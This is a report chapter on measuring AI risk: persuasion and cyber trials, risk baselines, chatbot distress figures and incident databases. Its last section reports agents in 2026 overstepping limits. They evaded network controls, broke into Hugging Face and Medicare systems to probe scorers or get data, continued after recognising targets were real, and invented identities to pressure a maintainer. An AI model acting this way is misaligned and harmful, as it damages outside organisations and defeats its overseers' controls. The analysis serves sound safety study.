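The lead over the coached debaters comes from the second experiment alone, so it isn't exactly comparable with the others. During coaching, these debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching made no statistically significant difference to their results.

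AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when Hackenburg and colleagues restricted it to messages of human length at human speed. It normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under the restriction, the number of factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims closely tracked the size of the persuasive effect, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

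In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control group. Professional canvassers, whose firm had fundraised for the charity for years, raised it by 6.6 pence.

These effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

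The experiments compare AI with people, rather than comparing people who use AI with people who don't. What AI adds in practice therefore depends on what it replaces. It adds about 6 points per conversation if a campaign would otherwise hire canvassers, and about 13 if the conversation would otherwise not happen. Neither figure measures harm, since changing someone's mind about a policy is an ordinary part of politics. But false claims also worked, so a dishonest campaign would probably gain a similar advantage.

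An AI persuader would first have to get people to talk to it. The participants were paid volunteers who spent about 14 minutes on a typical conversation about policy, and few people would talk to an unknown sender for that long. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that human persuaders may do better face to face, or with people who already know and trust them.

### A simulated attack with no comparison group

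AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to test how well AI models carry out computer attacks. A full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that human experts would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's new model showed significant improvement on simulated attacks. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the version in that evaluation completed the full attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version tested in May did so in 6 of 10.

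With only ten attempts, a gap at least this large would occur by chance more than a third of the time even if both versions were equally capable. A second simulation, Cooling Tower, provides better evidence of progress. No model had completed it before, and AISI found that the newer version did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

These tests measure what a model can do by itself. They didn't compare human attackers using AI with human attackers working without it, so they don't show how many more attacks would succeed because of the model. The 20-hour estimate doesn't show this either, because it suggests how much skilled labour the model could save, but not whether a shortage of skilled labour was holding attackers back.

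The simulated networks were also small and undefended, and the model started with access to them. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported after the April test that the model couldn't reliably attack well-protected networks autonomously. Real organisations' defences vary widely, so the result may be more relevant to a neglected office network than to a bank.

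A proper uplift trial would give the same target to attackers with AI and attackers without it. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) studies people using AI, but its main subject was a single computer science student who was new to hacking contests. It also surveyed 29 people who had tried such a contest. The student's progress with AI can't show how well the student would have done without it.

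Capability tests are still useful as a warning. A model that can't complete any part of an attack is unlikely to help a skilled attacker much. Once a model can complete the whole attack, researchers have a reason to measure uplift. These results are also a reason to repeat the 2024 assessment of software that searches for security flaws, in which Kapoor and colleagues assumed that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders.

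### The moving baseline

Even a well-designed experiment can give a reassuring answer if researchers choose the wrong comparison. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that some sceptics played down Mythos Preview because GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of tests. This comparison is useful for judging how much one model adds to the other, but it doesn't measure how much the two together add to a world without either.

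Small increases in risk can accumulate unnoticed if developers compare each new model only with its predecessor. Suppose each model makes a certain crime 5 per cent more likely to succeed than the model before it did, and developers add safeguards only when the increase is at least 10 per cent. They would never add any, even though after 12 models the crime would be 80 per cent more likely to succeed than at the start. If they instead compared each model with the situation before the first one, they would add safeguards at the second model, when the total increase passed 10 per cent.

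Marginal risk can be measured against a pre-AI baseline, which leaves out modern AI systems (for example, by assuming only the technology of 2023), or a post-AI baseline, which includes the riskiest models already available. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews developers' safety policies and criticizes them for being inconsistent about which baseline they use.

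The problem gets worse when companies compare themselves with competitors. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found that some companies' rules let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models, and a criminal needs only one. Each company can truthfully claim that withdrawing its model would change almost nothing. The shares of harm then add up to almost zero even though the harm is real, whereas in the earlier fraud example they added up to more than 100 per cent.

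*Marginal risk is BS*, a forum post, rejects this excuse with an analogy. A laboratory with a 1 per cent monthly chance of starting a pandemic isn't justified by the existence of another that is just as careless. The analogy is convincing for accidents, because the risks add up. If the two laboratories are independent, the second raises the monthly chance from 1 per cent to 1.99 per cent. The analogy fits misuse less well, because a criminal who already has one capable model may gain little from another.

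The proposed remedy is a fixed baseline. GovAI lists the state of the world at an earlier date as one option, alongside human performance and a company's own previous model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes fixed historical standards from assessments of what each model adds. When the baseline date is fixed, small increases add up in the results instead of becoming part of the next baseline.

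A fixed baseline becomes harder to reproduce as AI spreads into search engines and other everyday tools. In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues had to block AI on participants' devices and on the network, and four of the 76 people in the internet group still reported using it occasionally. A company deciding whether to release a model still needs to compare it with the latest ones. Publishing both comparisons would make it harder to present a small increase in risk over the latest models as a small overall risk.

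### Attackers, defenders and scale

Experiments mostly measure how well an attack works, not how many people attempt it. If 1,000 people a year attempt a crime and 1 per cent succeed, there are 10 successful crimes. If AI raises the success rate to 1.4 per cent, there are 14. But if AI also makes the crime easy enough that 3,000 people attempt it, there are 42. A trial would show a 1.4-fold increase, while the number of successful crimes would have grown 4.2-fold. The newcomers may be less capable, which would reduce that figure, but a trial can't measure how many newcomers there will be because the researchers decide how many people take part.

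Volunteers also don't behave like criminals, because they have permission, equipment and no fear of arrest. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) says that recruiting a truly representative group of participants is probably impossible. It also notes that some threats involve groups or institutions, whose members can share skills. A trial of people working alone could overestimate what AI adds for such a group if its members already have the skills that individuals lack, or underestimate it if AI helps them coordinate. For the same reasons, a trial can't replace forecasts of how much AI changes the risk of an epidemic.

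Defenders also respond to new capabilities. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic launched an initiative worth over $100 million to secure critical software when it announced Mythos Preview. A model that does very well in a simulation may cause little harm if defenders fix flaws before attackers find them, but if defenders are slow, the harm could be greater than an experiment with well-maintained systems would suggest. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask about existing defences and new ones in separate steps.

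Experiments also miss effects that appear only at scale. Hackenburg and colleagues measured individual conversations, but a person might have dozens with AI before an election. Nobody knows whether those effects would build up or whether people would stop listening. Opposing campaigns could also use the same models and partly cancel each other out. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that power might then shift to the companies that supply the AI, because they could decide which positions their models argue for.

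## Usage data and incident records

Evidence about exposure-driven risks comes mainly from systems already in wide use, because trials can miss harms that are rare or appear only at scale. Companies hold data on what their users do, and public databases collect reports of individual incidents.

Recommender systems are the usual example of an exposure-driven risk, but OpenAI's figures on users in distress show that popular chatbots also reach a huge number of people.

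### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the share of weekly ChatGPT users who show signs of three problems. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) put the number of weekly users at more than 800 million. The table multiplies each share by the number of weekly users.

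| Sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Each rate is tiny, but the highest still represents 1.2 million people. The three rows can't be added to make 2.96 million, because some users show more than one sign. The number of users who show at least one sign must be between 1.2 million and 2.96 million.

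OpenAI calls the rates initial estimates that may change materially. Rare events are hard to count because even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. If a detector wrongly flagged only 0.05 per cent of the users who show no suicidal signs, it would raise about 400,000 false alarms among 800 million people, or a third of a total of 1.2 million flagged users. A stricter detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more people in danger, so OpenAI accepts some false positives.

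The figures also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. As OpenAI points out, some people in any large population are suicidal or psychotic. People who already feel desperate may be more likely to confide in a chatbot, especially at night or when they can't afford a therapist. In that case, heavy use and distress would be correlated even if the chatbot did no harm, or did some good.

To find out whether the chatbot adds to distress, researchers would have to compare its users with similar people who don't use it. Non-users have no chat logs, so researchers would need to ask both groups the same questions. Ideally they would also assign access at random, since otherwise the two groups may have differed from the start.

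Suppose such a trial has 100,000 people in each group, and 300 of the non-users report suicidal planning. If 450 of the users do, the difference is far too large to be chance, but if only 330 do, it could easily be. Yet an increase of 30 per 100,000 would mean 240,000 more people in danger among 800 million users. The effect of an exposure-driven risk can therefore be too small for a big trial to detect and still do a lot of harm in total. An average can also hide opposite effects, if the chatbot helps some people and makes others worse.

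Distress that began elsewhere still matters because ChatGPT's reply could ease or worsen it. OpenAI estimates that a model update reduced replies that fell short of its guidelines by 65 per cent in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by about 80 per cent in those about emotional reliance. These are relative reductions, so the number of people helped depends on the starting rate. If 10 per cent of the 1.2 million people had been getting a poor reply each week, the number would have fallen from 120,000 to 42,000. If 1 per cent had, it would have fallen from 12,000 to 4,200.

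In a separate test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, automated graders judged 91 per cent of the new model's replies acceptable, up from 77 per cent for the previous version. OpenAI picked conversations that were likely to make the model fail, so the remaining 9 per cent should not be applied to all 1.2 million people. Clinicians also disagreed about what makes a good reply, reaching the same verdict 71 to 77 per cent of the time, depending on the subject.

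Multiplying the 2025 rates by a later number of users does not give a current figure, because the users, the model and the detector may all have changed since then. OpenAI also warned that its future measurements might not be comparable with those from 2025.

### How a case enters an incident database

Usage data cover everyone who uses a product, but the company decides what to measure and what to publish. Incident databases are open to the public and cover many companies. The AI Incident Database, one of the best known, relies on news reports that its editors find or that specialists and members of the public submit. According to *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), the editors merge reports about the same event into one entry.

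A harm therefore enters the database only after someone notices it and connects it with AI, a journalist writes about it, and someone submits the article. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told Booth that the world's reporting covers only a fraction of what people experience.

The number of incidents recorded also depends on what interests the editors. By the numbering in Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*, the database gained 101 incidents from August to October 2025. Atherton counted 108 for the next three months, and the numbering implies 109 for the three after that. The database then gained 148 from May to July 2026, over a third more than in the previous three months. But 15 of those concern Kosovo, where Atherton had come across fake election videos and then searched local coverage for older cases. Some of the other incidents added happened as long ago as 2020. He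 warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

Entries also differ greatly in size, but each counts once. In one of the 148, a scammer apparently cloned the voice of a Washington man's daughter to extort $13,000. In another, Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an automated system that scans the news, listed about 17,000 items in September 2026. The AI Incident Database had reached number 1618 by the end of July. The OECD's total is about ten times as large partly because it includes "hazards", meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm. One listed hazard is a speech in which the head of an Australian bank warned of job cuts.

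Incident databases are poor at recording harms that build up slowly. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) points out that both databases it used define an incident as a single event, and one also requires the event to be sudden. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, has the same difficulty with dependence on chatbots and subtle persuasion, because these rarely produce a particular event that someone could report. The three databases it draws on also rely mainly on English-language sources, and none of the entries contains a child's own account.

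This is a serious limitation for exposure-driven risks, because a harm that is minor for each person rarely makes the news, however many people it affects. If a chatbot made ten million people slightly lonelier, an incident database might contain nothing about it, or only a single entry about a user whose family sued.

### Rating the severity of incidents

A misread name at a graduation ceremony and a death each count as one incident, so researchers also need to know how severe each incident was. The MIT AI Incident Tracker tries to measure this by using a language model to read the reports in the AI Incident Database and rate each incident for 13 kinds of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and violations of human rights. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* sets out five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Ten of the 13 categories come from an earlier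 scheme by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the MIT team added psychological harm, harm to people's knowledge and beliefs, and the sexual exploitation of children.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* covers about 1,600 incidents, according to the initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. The tracker's creators acknowledge that rating incidents one at a time leaves out diffuse harms that build up across many events, such as the displacement of workers. It probably leaves out diffuse environmental damage too. In an older version of the tracker, only one incident scored above negligible for direct environmental damage, but that count is little guide to the effects of data centres' electricity use, which isn't part of any single incident.

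It is also unclear how far the severity ratings can be trusted. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two people with backgrounds in AI research independently rated 10 incidents for 10 kinds of harm, using the same instructions as the model. Their agreement was 0.31, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They then settled their differences, and the team compared eight language models' ratings with the agreed ones. On severity, several models matched the agreed ratings at least as closely as the two people had matched each other.

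That standard is low, and it is slightly easier for the models to meet because two people who have discussed their disagreements have probably corrected some of their mistakes. Ten incidents are enough to find faults in the instructions, which was the purpose of the pilot, but not enough to show that the ratings are accurate. The team plans a larger study.

The tracker is more useful for broad patterns. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a growing share of each year's incidents from 2021 to 2025, as did intentional harms. Tools that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of the reports. Booth adds that reports of misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025. Fraud is an old crime, so its share would be expected to grow if AI mostly amplifies existing hazards, but also if journalists had become more interested in deepfakes.

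### Why rising counts are hard to interpret

Reports to the AI Incident Database rose by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, and the 2025 total had passed that of 2024 by October, Booth reports. This could mean that AI had become more harmful, that more people were using it, or that a larger share of the harm was reaching the news. The three multiply:

**reports = people exposed × harms per person exposed × share of harms reported**

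In this invented example, a chatbot begins with 10 million users. It harms 20 of every million users, and 5 per cent of those cases reach a database.

| Change | Users | Harmed per million | Share reported | People harmed | Reports | Reports per million users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 million | 20 | 5% | 200 | 10 | 1 |
| Twice the users | 20 million | 20 | 5% | 400 | 20 | 1 |
| Twice the harm per user | 10 million | 40 | 5% | 400 | 20 | 2 |
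| Twice the reporting | 10 million | 20 | 10% | 200 | 20 | 2 |
| Three times the users, half the harm per user | 30 million | 10 | 5% | 300 | 15 | 0.5 |

Reports double in three of the rows, each for a different reason. Dividing reports by the number of users identifies the row in which the chatbot only became more popular. Reports per million users are 2 in the other two rows, so analysts need some independent evidence about reporting to tell whether the chatbot became more dangerous or journalists became more attentive.

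Analysts can reliably compare incident counts from one year to the next only if the share of incidents reported stays constant, and it probably doesn't. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, explains that public attention to AI brings in more reports just as use is growing, while incidents that have become routine may no longer get any coverage. Companies' own disclosures are also biased, because companies that spend more on detecting abuse find more of it and can look worse than less careful ones.

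In the last row of the table, the rate of harm falls, so each user is safer than before, yet 100 more people come to harm. The rate is the right figure for a company choosing between two versions of a product, but the total matters more for a health service that has to treat the victims.

### Finding a denominator

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, propose a way to separate harm from exposure. An analyst first writes a precise question that names who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event counts and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for two successive periods and compares their growth. There are four possible results:

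- **Escalating:** harm per exposure is growing, and exposure is growing or steady.
- **Mitigating:** exposure is growing, but harm per exposure is steady or falling.
- **Concentrating:** exposure is falling, but harm per exposure is steady or growing.
- **Receding:** harm per exposure is falling, and exposure is falling or steady.

If the evidence is too weak, the analyst is supposed to say so and leave the case unclassified. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the experts' plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude, for example from 100 cases to more than 10,000.

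"Mitigating" is too favorable a name for the second result, because it would include the last row of the table, where the number of victims rises by half. Mengesha and colleagues think the pattern suggests that safeguards are working, but harm per user could also fall because newer users are less vulnerable than early ones.

The paper's own example, again about chatbots and suicide, is the number of conversations in which a chatbot encourages suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fails to discourage them, when people in the United States seek support over them. The denominator is the number of conversations in which people seek such support. This suits the question much better than the number of all ChatGPT users, because someone who only asks for recipes was never exposed to this harm.

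A search of the AI Incident Database found two matching incidents for 2024, both suicides, and 12 for 2025. The 12 are estimated to contain between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Six concern individual people, and three describe safety tests. The other three are broader and include a warning from the American Psychological Association and a statement by OpenAI about its users. Nearly all of the 2025 total must come from entries that each cover many conversations. Recorded cases rose at least 5,000-fold, but much of that increase could result from someone publishing a large number.

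Self-driving cars are easier to study because companies that test them on California's public roads have to report every collision, and the state also records the miles driven. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this better data to check the AI Incident Database. The paper examines 75 incidents involving self-driving vehicles between July 2014 and February 2025, and uses statistical methods to sort each period into phases like those of an epidemic, such as rapid expansion or a steady level. There were no incidents in 57 per cent of months, and reports arrived 170 days late on average.

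Phases inferred from the database alone agreed with those from the mandatory reports hardly more often than chance (Abraham and colleagues give a score of 0.062, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Experts who read the same data did better and found turning points that did not show up in the statistics. This is the strongest evidence here against inferring risk directly from a database of news reports, though it concerns one technology with few incidents. The signal might be clearer for a subject with hundreds of reports a year.

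Deepfakes have no usage measure equivalent to miles driven. As a proxy, Abraham and colleagues counted the "stars" that programmers had given to eight popular deepfake programs on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and halved the stars' weight every two years. This may track programmers' interest fairly well, but it misses people who make deepfakes with phone apps. It also counts the people who make deepfakes, whereas exposure concerns the people deepfakes can harm. For voice-clone fraud, Mengesha and colleagues suggest combining census data with surveys of how many people scammers have contacted, which comes closer to measuring exposure.

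Incident rates can also mislead when the denominator is chosen for convenience. The OECD notes that AI incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but this share would fall if journalists wrote more about AI companies' stock prices, even if harm per user stayed the same.

### Privacy incidents that AI created or worsened

Most incident databases don't record whether AI created a danger or added to an old one. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2023) recorded this for privacy incidents in *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks*. They started with the AIAAIC repository of AI incidents and controversies, which held 1,049 cases in August 2023. Of the 364 labelled as privacy issues, they kept 310 in which a deployed product used AI or algorithms and put its users' privacy at risk. They also checked a random tenth of the cases without that label and found 11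 more, for a total of 321.

The baseline was a classification of privacy risks that the legal scholar Daniel Solove published in 2006, before modern AI was common in products. Two coders discussed every incident and decided whether AI had created a privacy risk, worsened one or made no meaningful difference. AI had created or worsened a risk in 298 of the 321 incidents (92.8 per cent).

Lee and colleagues don't divide the 298 incidents into created and worsened, but they give figures for each of 12 types of privacy risk. Many incidents involve several types, so the figures add up to 820 labels. The shares below assume that a type had no unchanged cases if Lee and colleagues mention none.

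| AI's role | Meaning | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Created | AI is what makes the risk possible | 251 (31%) | Software that claims to infer sexual orientation from a photograph |
| Worsened | AI increases the scale, scope, frequency or intensity of a risk with another root cause | 436 (53%) | A policing platform in Xinjiang that combines camera footage with health and banking records |
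| Unchanged | The risk would be much the same without AI | 133 (16%) | Hackers who broke into a company that stores security-camera footage |

The middle category combines two of the three mechanisms, more intense harm and wider reach. Surveillance and intrusion into people's physical space account for 288 of its 436 labels, and Lee and colleagues describe both as growing in scale and ubiquity. Much of what they call worsening is therefore greater exposure.

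The distinction between risks that AI created and risks it worsened is less clear. All 124 cases of identifying people count as created, though Lee and colleagues say that people already did this by hand, for instance by tagging friends in photographs. AI added speed, scale, reach and the ability to work with poor images. If these cases counted as worsened, the created share would fall from 31 per cent to 15 and the worsened share would rise to 68. Deepfake pornography, which they also count as created, could be reclassified for the same reason, since people already faked such images with photo editors.

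The coders agreed closely on which types of risk an incident involved, with an average score of 0.94 on 65 cases they coded separately. But they decided AI's role together in discussion, so there is no comparable score for the decision that matters most here.

The 92.8 per cent is also calculated only from incidents recorded in a database about AI. An ordinary data leak at a company that uses AI is less likely to be recorded there, so the true share of unchanged cases may be higher. The cases date from 2012 to 2023, and many involve face recognition, cameras and tracking. Few involve the chatbots that people now tell about their illnesses and personal problems, and the coding does not cover how AI has changed privacy since 2023.

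## Case reports of AI agents acting without authorization

Most incident databases rely on news reports, which seldom show why an AI system acted as it did. The 2026 break-ins by AI agents are better documented because developers had logs of the agents' actions, often including the reasoning the models wrote as they worked. Investigators could therefore look for signs that a person had chosen the target. In several cases nobody had chosen it, and it is not obvious whether such incidents are a new hazard or an old one.

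### Break-ins that nobody ordered

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. Each agent had to break into a practice program and retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

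OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. They also broke into a customer's application on another platform, Modal, and into parts of OpenAI's own research network. An internal research model drove most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

The two investigations differ somewhat on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI emphasises the search for test answers, while Wijk and colleagues think the attack was mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Most agents already had the right flag but expected the scorer to reject it because of how they had obtained it. OpenAI's scorer did not check how flags were obtained, so the attack did not help these agents.

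After OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs of its Claude models. It published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six runs, Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models to attack fictional targets in a simulation without internet access, but the models could reach the internet.

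- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of a fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of company data. In all four runs, its written reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real, but it continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used. The model had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but concluded that it was in a simulation.
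- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

On 18 June, a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, refused some information to an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research public spending on medicine. The agent got in anyway and opened non-public files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence it had opened patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

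### Attacks that people directed

People directed the AI in the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, deciding whom to spy on and using Claude to do much of the work. On 30 October 2026, Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, disclosed what looks like another directed attack. An outside attacker used AI agents to enter the company's internal systems and saw customers' names and email addresses, as described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Chainalysis Warns Customers After “Offensive Agentic” Security Incident*.

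Other recent attacks are harder to classify. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that an AI-powered hack in November took down some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions for days. In early December, the government had still not said who was responsible, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The same month, the AI search company Perplexity said it had blocked an autonomous agent that was trying to get credentials for its cloud services. Related attacks obtained such credentials at two other companies, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026).

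"Autonomous" describes how an agent carries out an attack, so a person may still have chosen the victim. An analyst can see immediately that these attacks are computer intrusions, but may not learn for months, if ever, whether anyone ordered them.

### An old event with a new source

The first step in the sorting procedure is to check whether this kind of event occurs without AI. Computer intrusion does, so analysts who classify the cases by event would put them all under an existing hazard. It is less clear how far AI has amplified that hazard.

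So far, the known harm from undirected agents is small compared with that from ordinary data breaches. The Medicare agent saw statistics and file names. By contrast, the 2024 attack on MediSecure, an Australian prescription service, exposed information about some 12.9 million people, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The frequency of incidents may be a greater concern. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about security incidents in which agents did things their users had not intended, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

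Classifying by source gives a different result. An intrusion normally starts with a person who wants to get in, but nobody at OpenAI wanted to get into Hugging Face or Medicare. Without AI agents there would have been no attacker, so the source is new. In the espionage campaign, the source was a group of spies and AI increased their capacity, so that case is an amplified hazard under either way of classifying it.

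The undirected cases can count as either amplified or new hazards, because the definitions describe an amplified hazard as a kind of event and a new hazard as a source of harm. An old kind of event with a new source fits both definitions, so analysts need to say whether they are classifying the event or its source.

Computer worms, which copy themselves from machine to machine, are a partial precedent. In the 1980s they were already breaking into computers that nobody had picked out as targets. A worm's author writes the break-in into the program, whereas the Medicare agent was told to research spending and arrived at the break-in along the way. Anthropic's cases are closer to the worm, because people did tell the models to attack something, though not a real company.

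The choice affects who takes precautions, and which ones.

| | Classified by event | Classified by source |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | Every organisation with computers online | The company that develops or runs the agent |
| What they ask | How could an intruder get in? | What might the agent do to finish its task? |
| Typical precautions | Strong passwords, software updates, checks on code from strangers | Clear limits on what the agent may touch, live monitoring, prompt warnings to anyone affected |
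| What they could overlook | Agents that someone could have stopped before they reached a victim | Criminals and spies using other companies' models |

Ordinary security helps against agents. Claude got into the three organisations with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and the public registry's security systems removed the malicious package.

Classifying by event can still mislead an organisation about which systems need protection. Security staff usually concentrate on what a thief would want. The Medicare portal was an old system with non-sensitive statistics, so a thief had little reason to break into it, but the agent was looking for statistics. An organisation that counts agents as a separate source of attacks has to consider systems that hold nothing worth stealing but might contain information an agent is looking for.

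When no one directed an agent to break in, the police also have no spy or thief to pursue, although the company that ran the agent may be liable. Australia is considering whether the Medicare breach violated its laws.

### How often agents overstep

Individual cases can't show how often agents act without authorization, because they don't show how many agents had a similar opportunity and stayed within their limits. AISI, the UK government's testing body, has published two sets of figures that give a rate.

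AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, covers 122 runs of a July hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, or 8 per cent, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the volunteer maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

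Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3 per cent). The five other models took none in their 44 runs. The runs influenced one another, which makes the gap between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol less certain. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity.

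The conditions were also unusually permissive. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made it look as if no permitted solution existed, but agents also exceeded their authorization in some runs that had the necessary instructions.

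In September, AISI compared three OpenAI models in a simulation where they could not harm real systems, again with the classifiers off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra still occasionally completed such an attack when AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

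Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. The main weakness of the test is that a model may behave differently if it detects a simulation. It might be more careful because someone is watching, or more reckless because the consequences aren't real.

OpenAI says Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions. OpenAI tested the models on web browsing and office work, whereas AISI gave them a hacking task, so both findings could be correct. OpenAI's result is probably more relevant to a company that wants an agent to handle invoices, and AISI's to one that wants to test its own network defences.

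Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 come to about one in 23,500, and AISI's 10 in 122 come to about one in 12. These rates are hard to compare because most of Anthropic's runs probably gave Claude no route to a real target, while AISI gave every agent internet access. Neither rate is an estimate of how often agents overstep in everyday use.

In its newest result, reported in December, AISI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra broke into Zero Energy, a well-defended simulated company network, in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the Hugging Face attack, failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the models' safeguards were off and no security team was there to respond. AISI had also told the models to break in, so the test measured their ability to do so, not how often they would do it unasked. The result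 suggests that an agent acting without authorization today could get into better-protected systems than the agents in July could.

### The case for blaming the tests

Nearly all of these incidents happened during tests with safeguards off, so careless testing may explain them better than any new hazard does. Willison (2026), a software developer, wrote that in the July incident AISI "accidentally attacked other companies". In that description, the agents are tools and the people who ran them made the mistake.

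Anthropic similarly argues that its own cases were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model pursues the wrong things. This is convincing for much of what happened, because someone had told Claude to attack and had wrongly told it that nothing it could reach was real. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that a company was real, and Anthropic accepts that Mythos 5 went further than it should have.

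In the Hugging Face case, the test design contributed in another way. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some may have been impossible. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so agents with solvable tasks were much less likely to end up there. But the agents on the board had worked around controls meant to keep them off the internet, and one of them reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". OpenAI describes the agents' behaviour as misaligned.

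The Medicare case is the hardest to blame on a badly designed hacking test, because the agent was not in a hacking test. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), OpenAI was evaluating the model, but the task was to look something up. Customers give agents such tasks every day, and some ask for information that isn't publicly available, so agents would still face this situation even if the tests were better.

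The safeguards that the testers had switched off may prevent harm in ordinary use. Anthropic says its public safeguards would have blocked the behaviour, and OpenAI says its product safeguards would have detected the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. AISI has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. If that continues as more people use capable agents, it will support the view that the hazard is mostly confined to laboratories.

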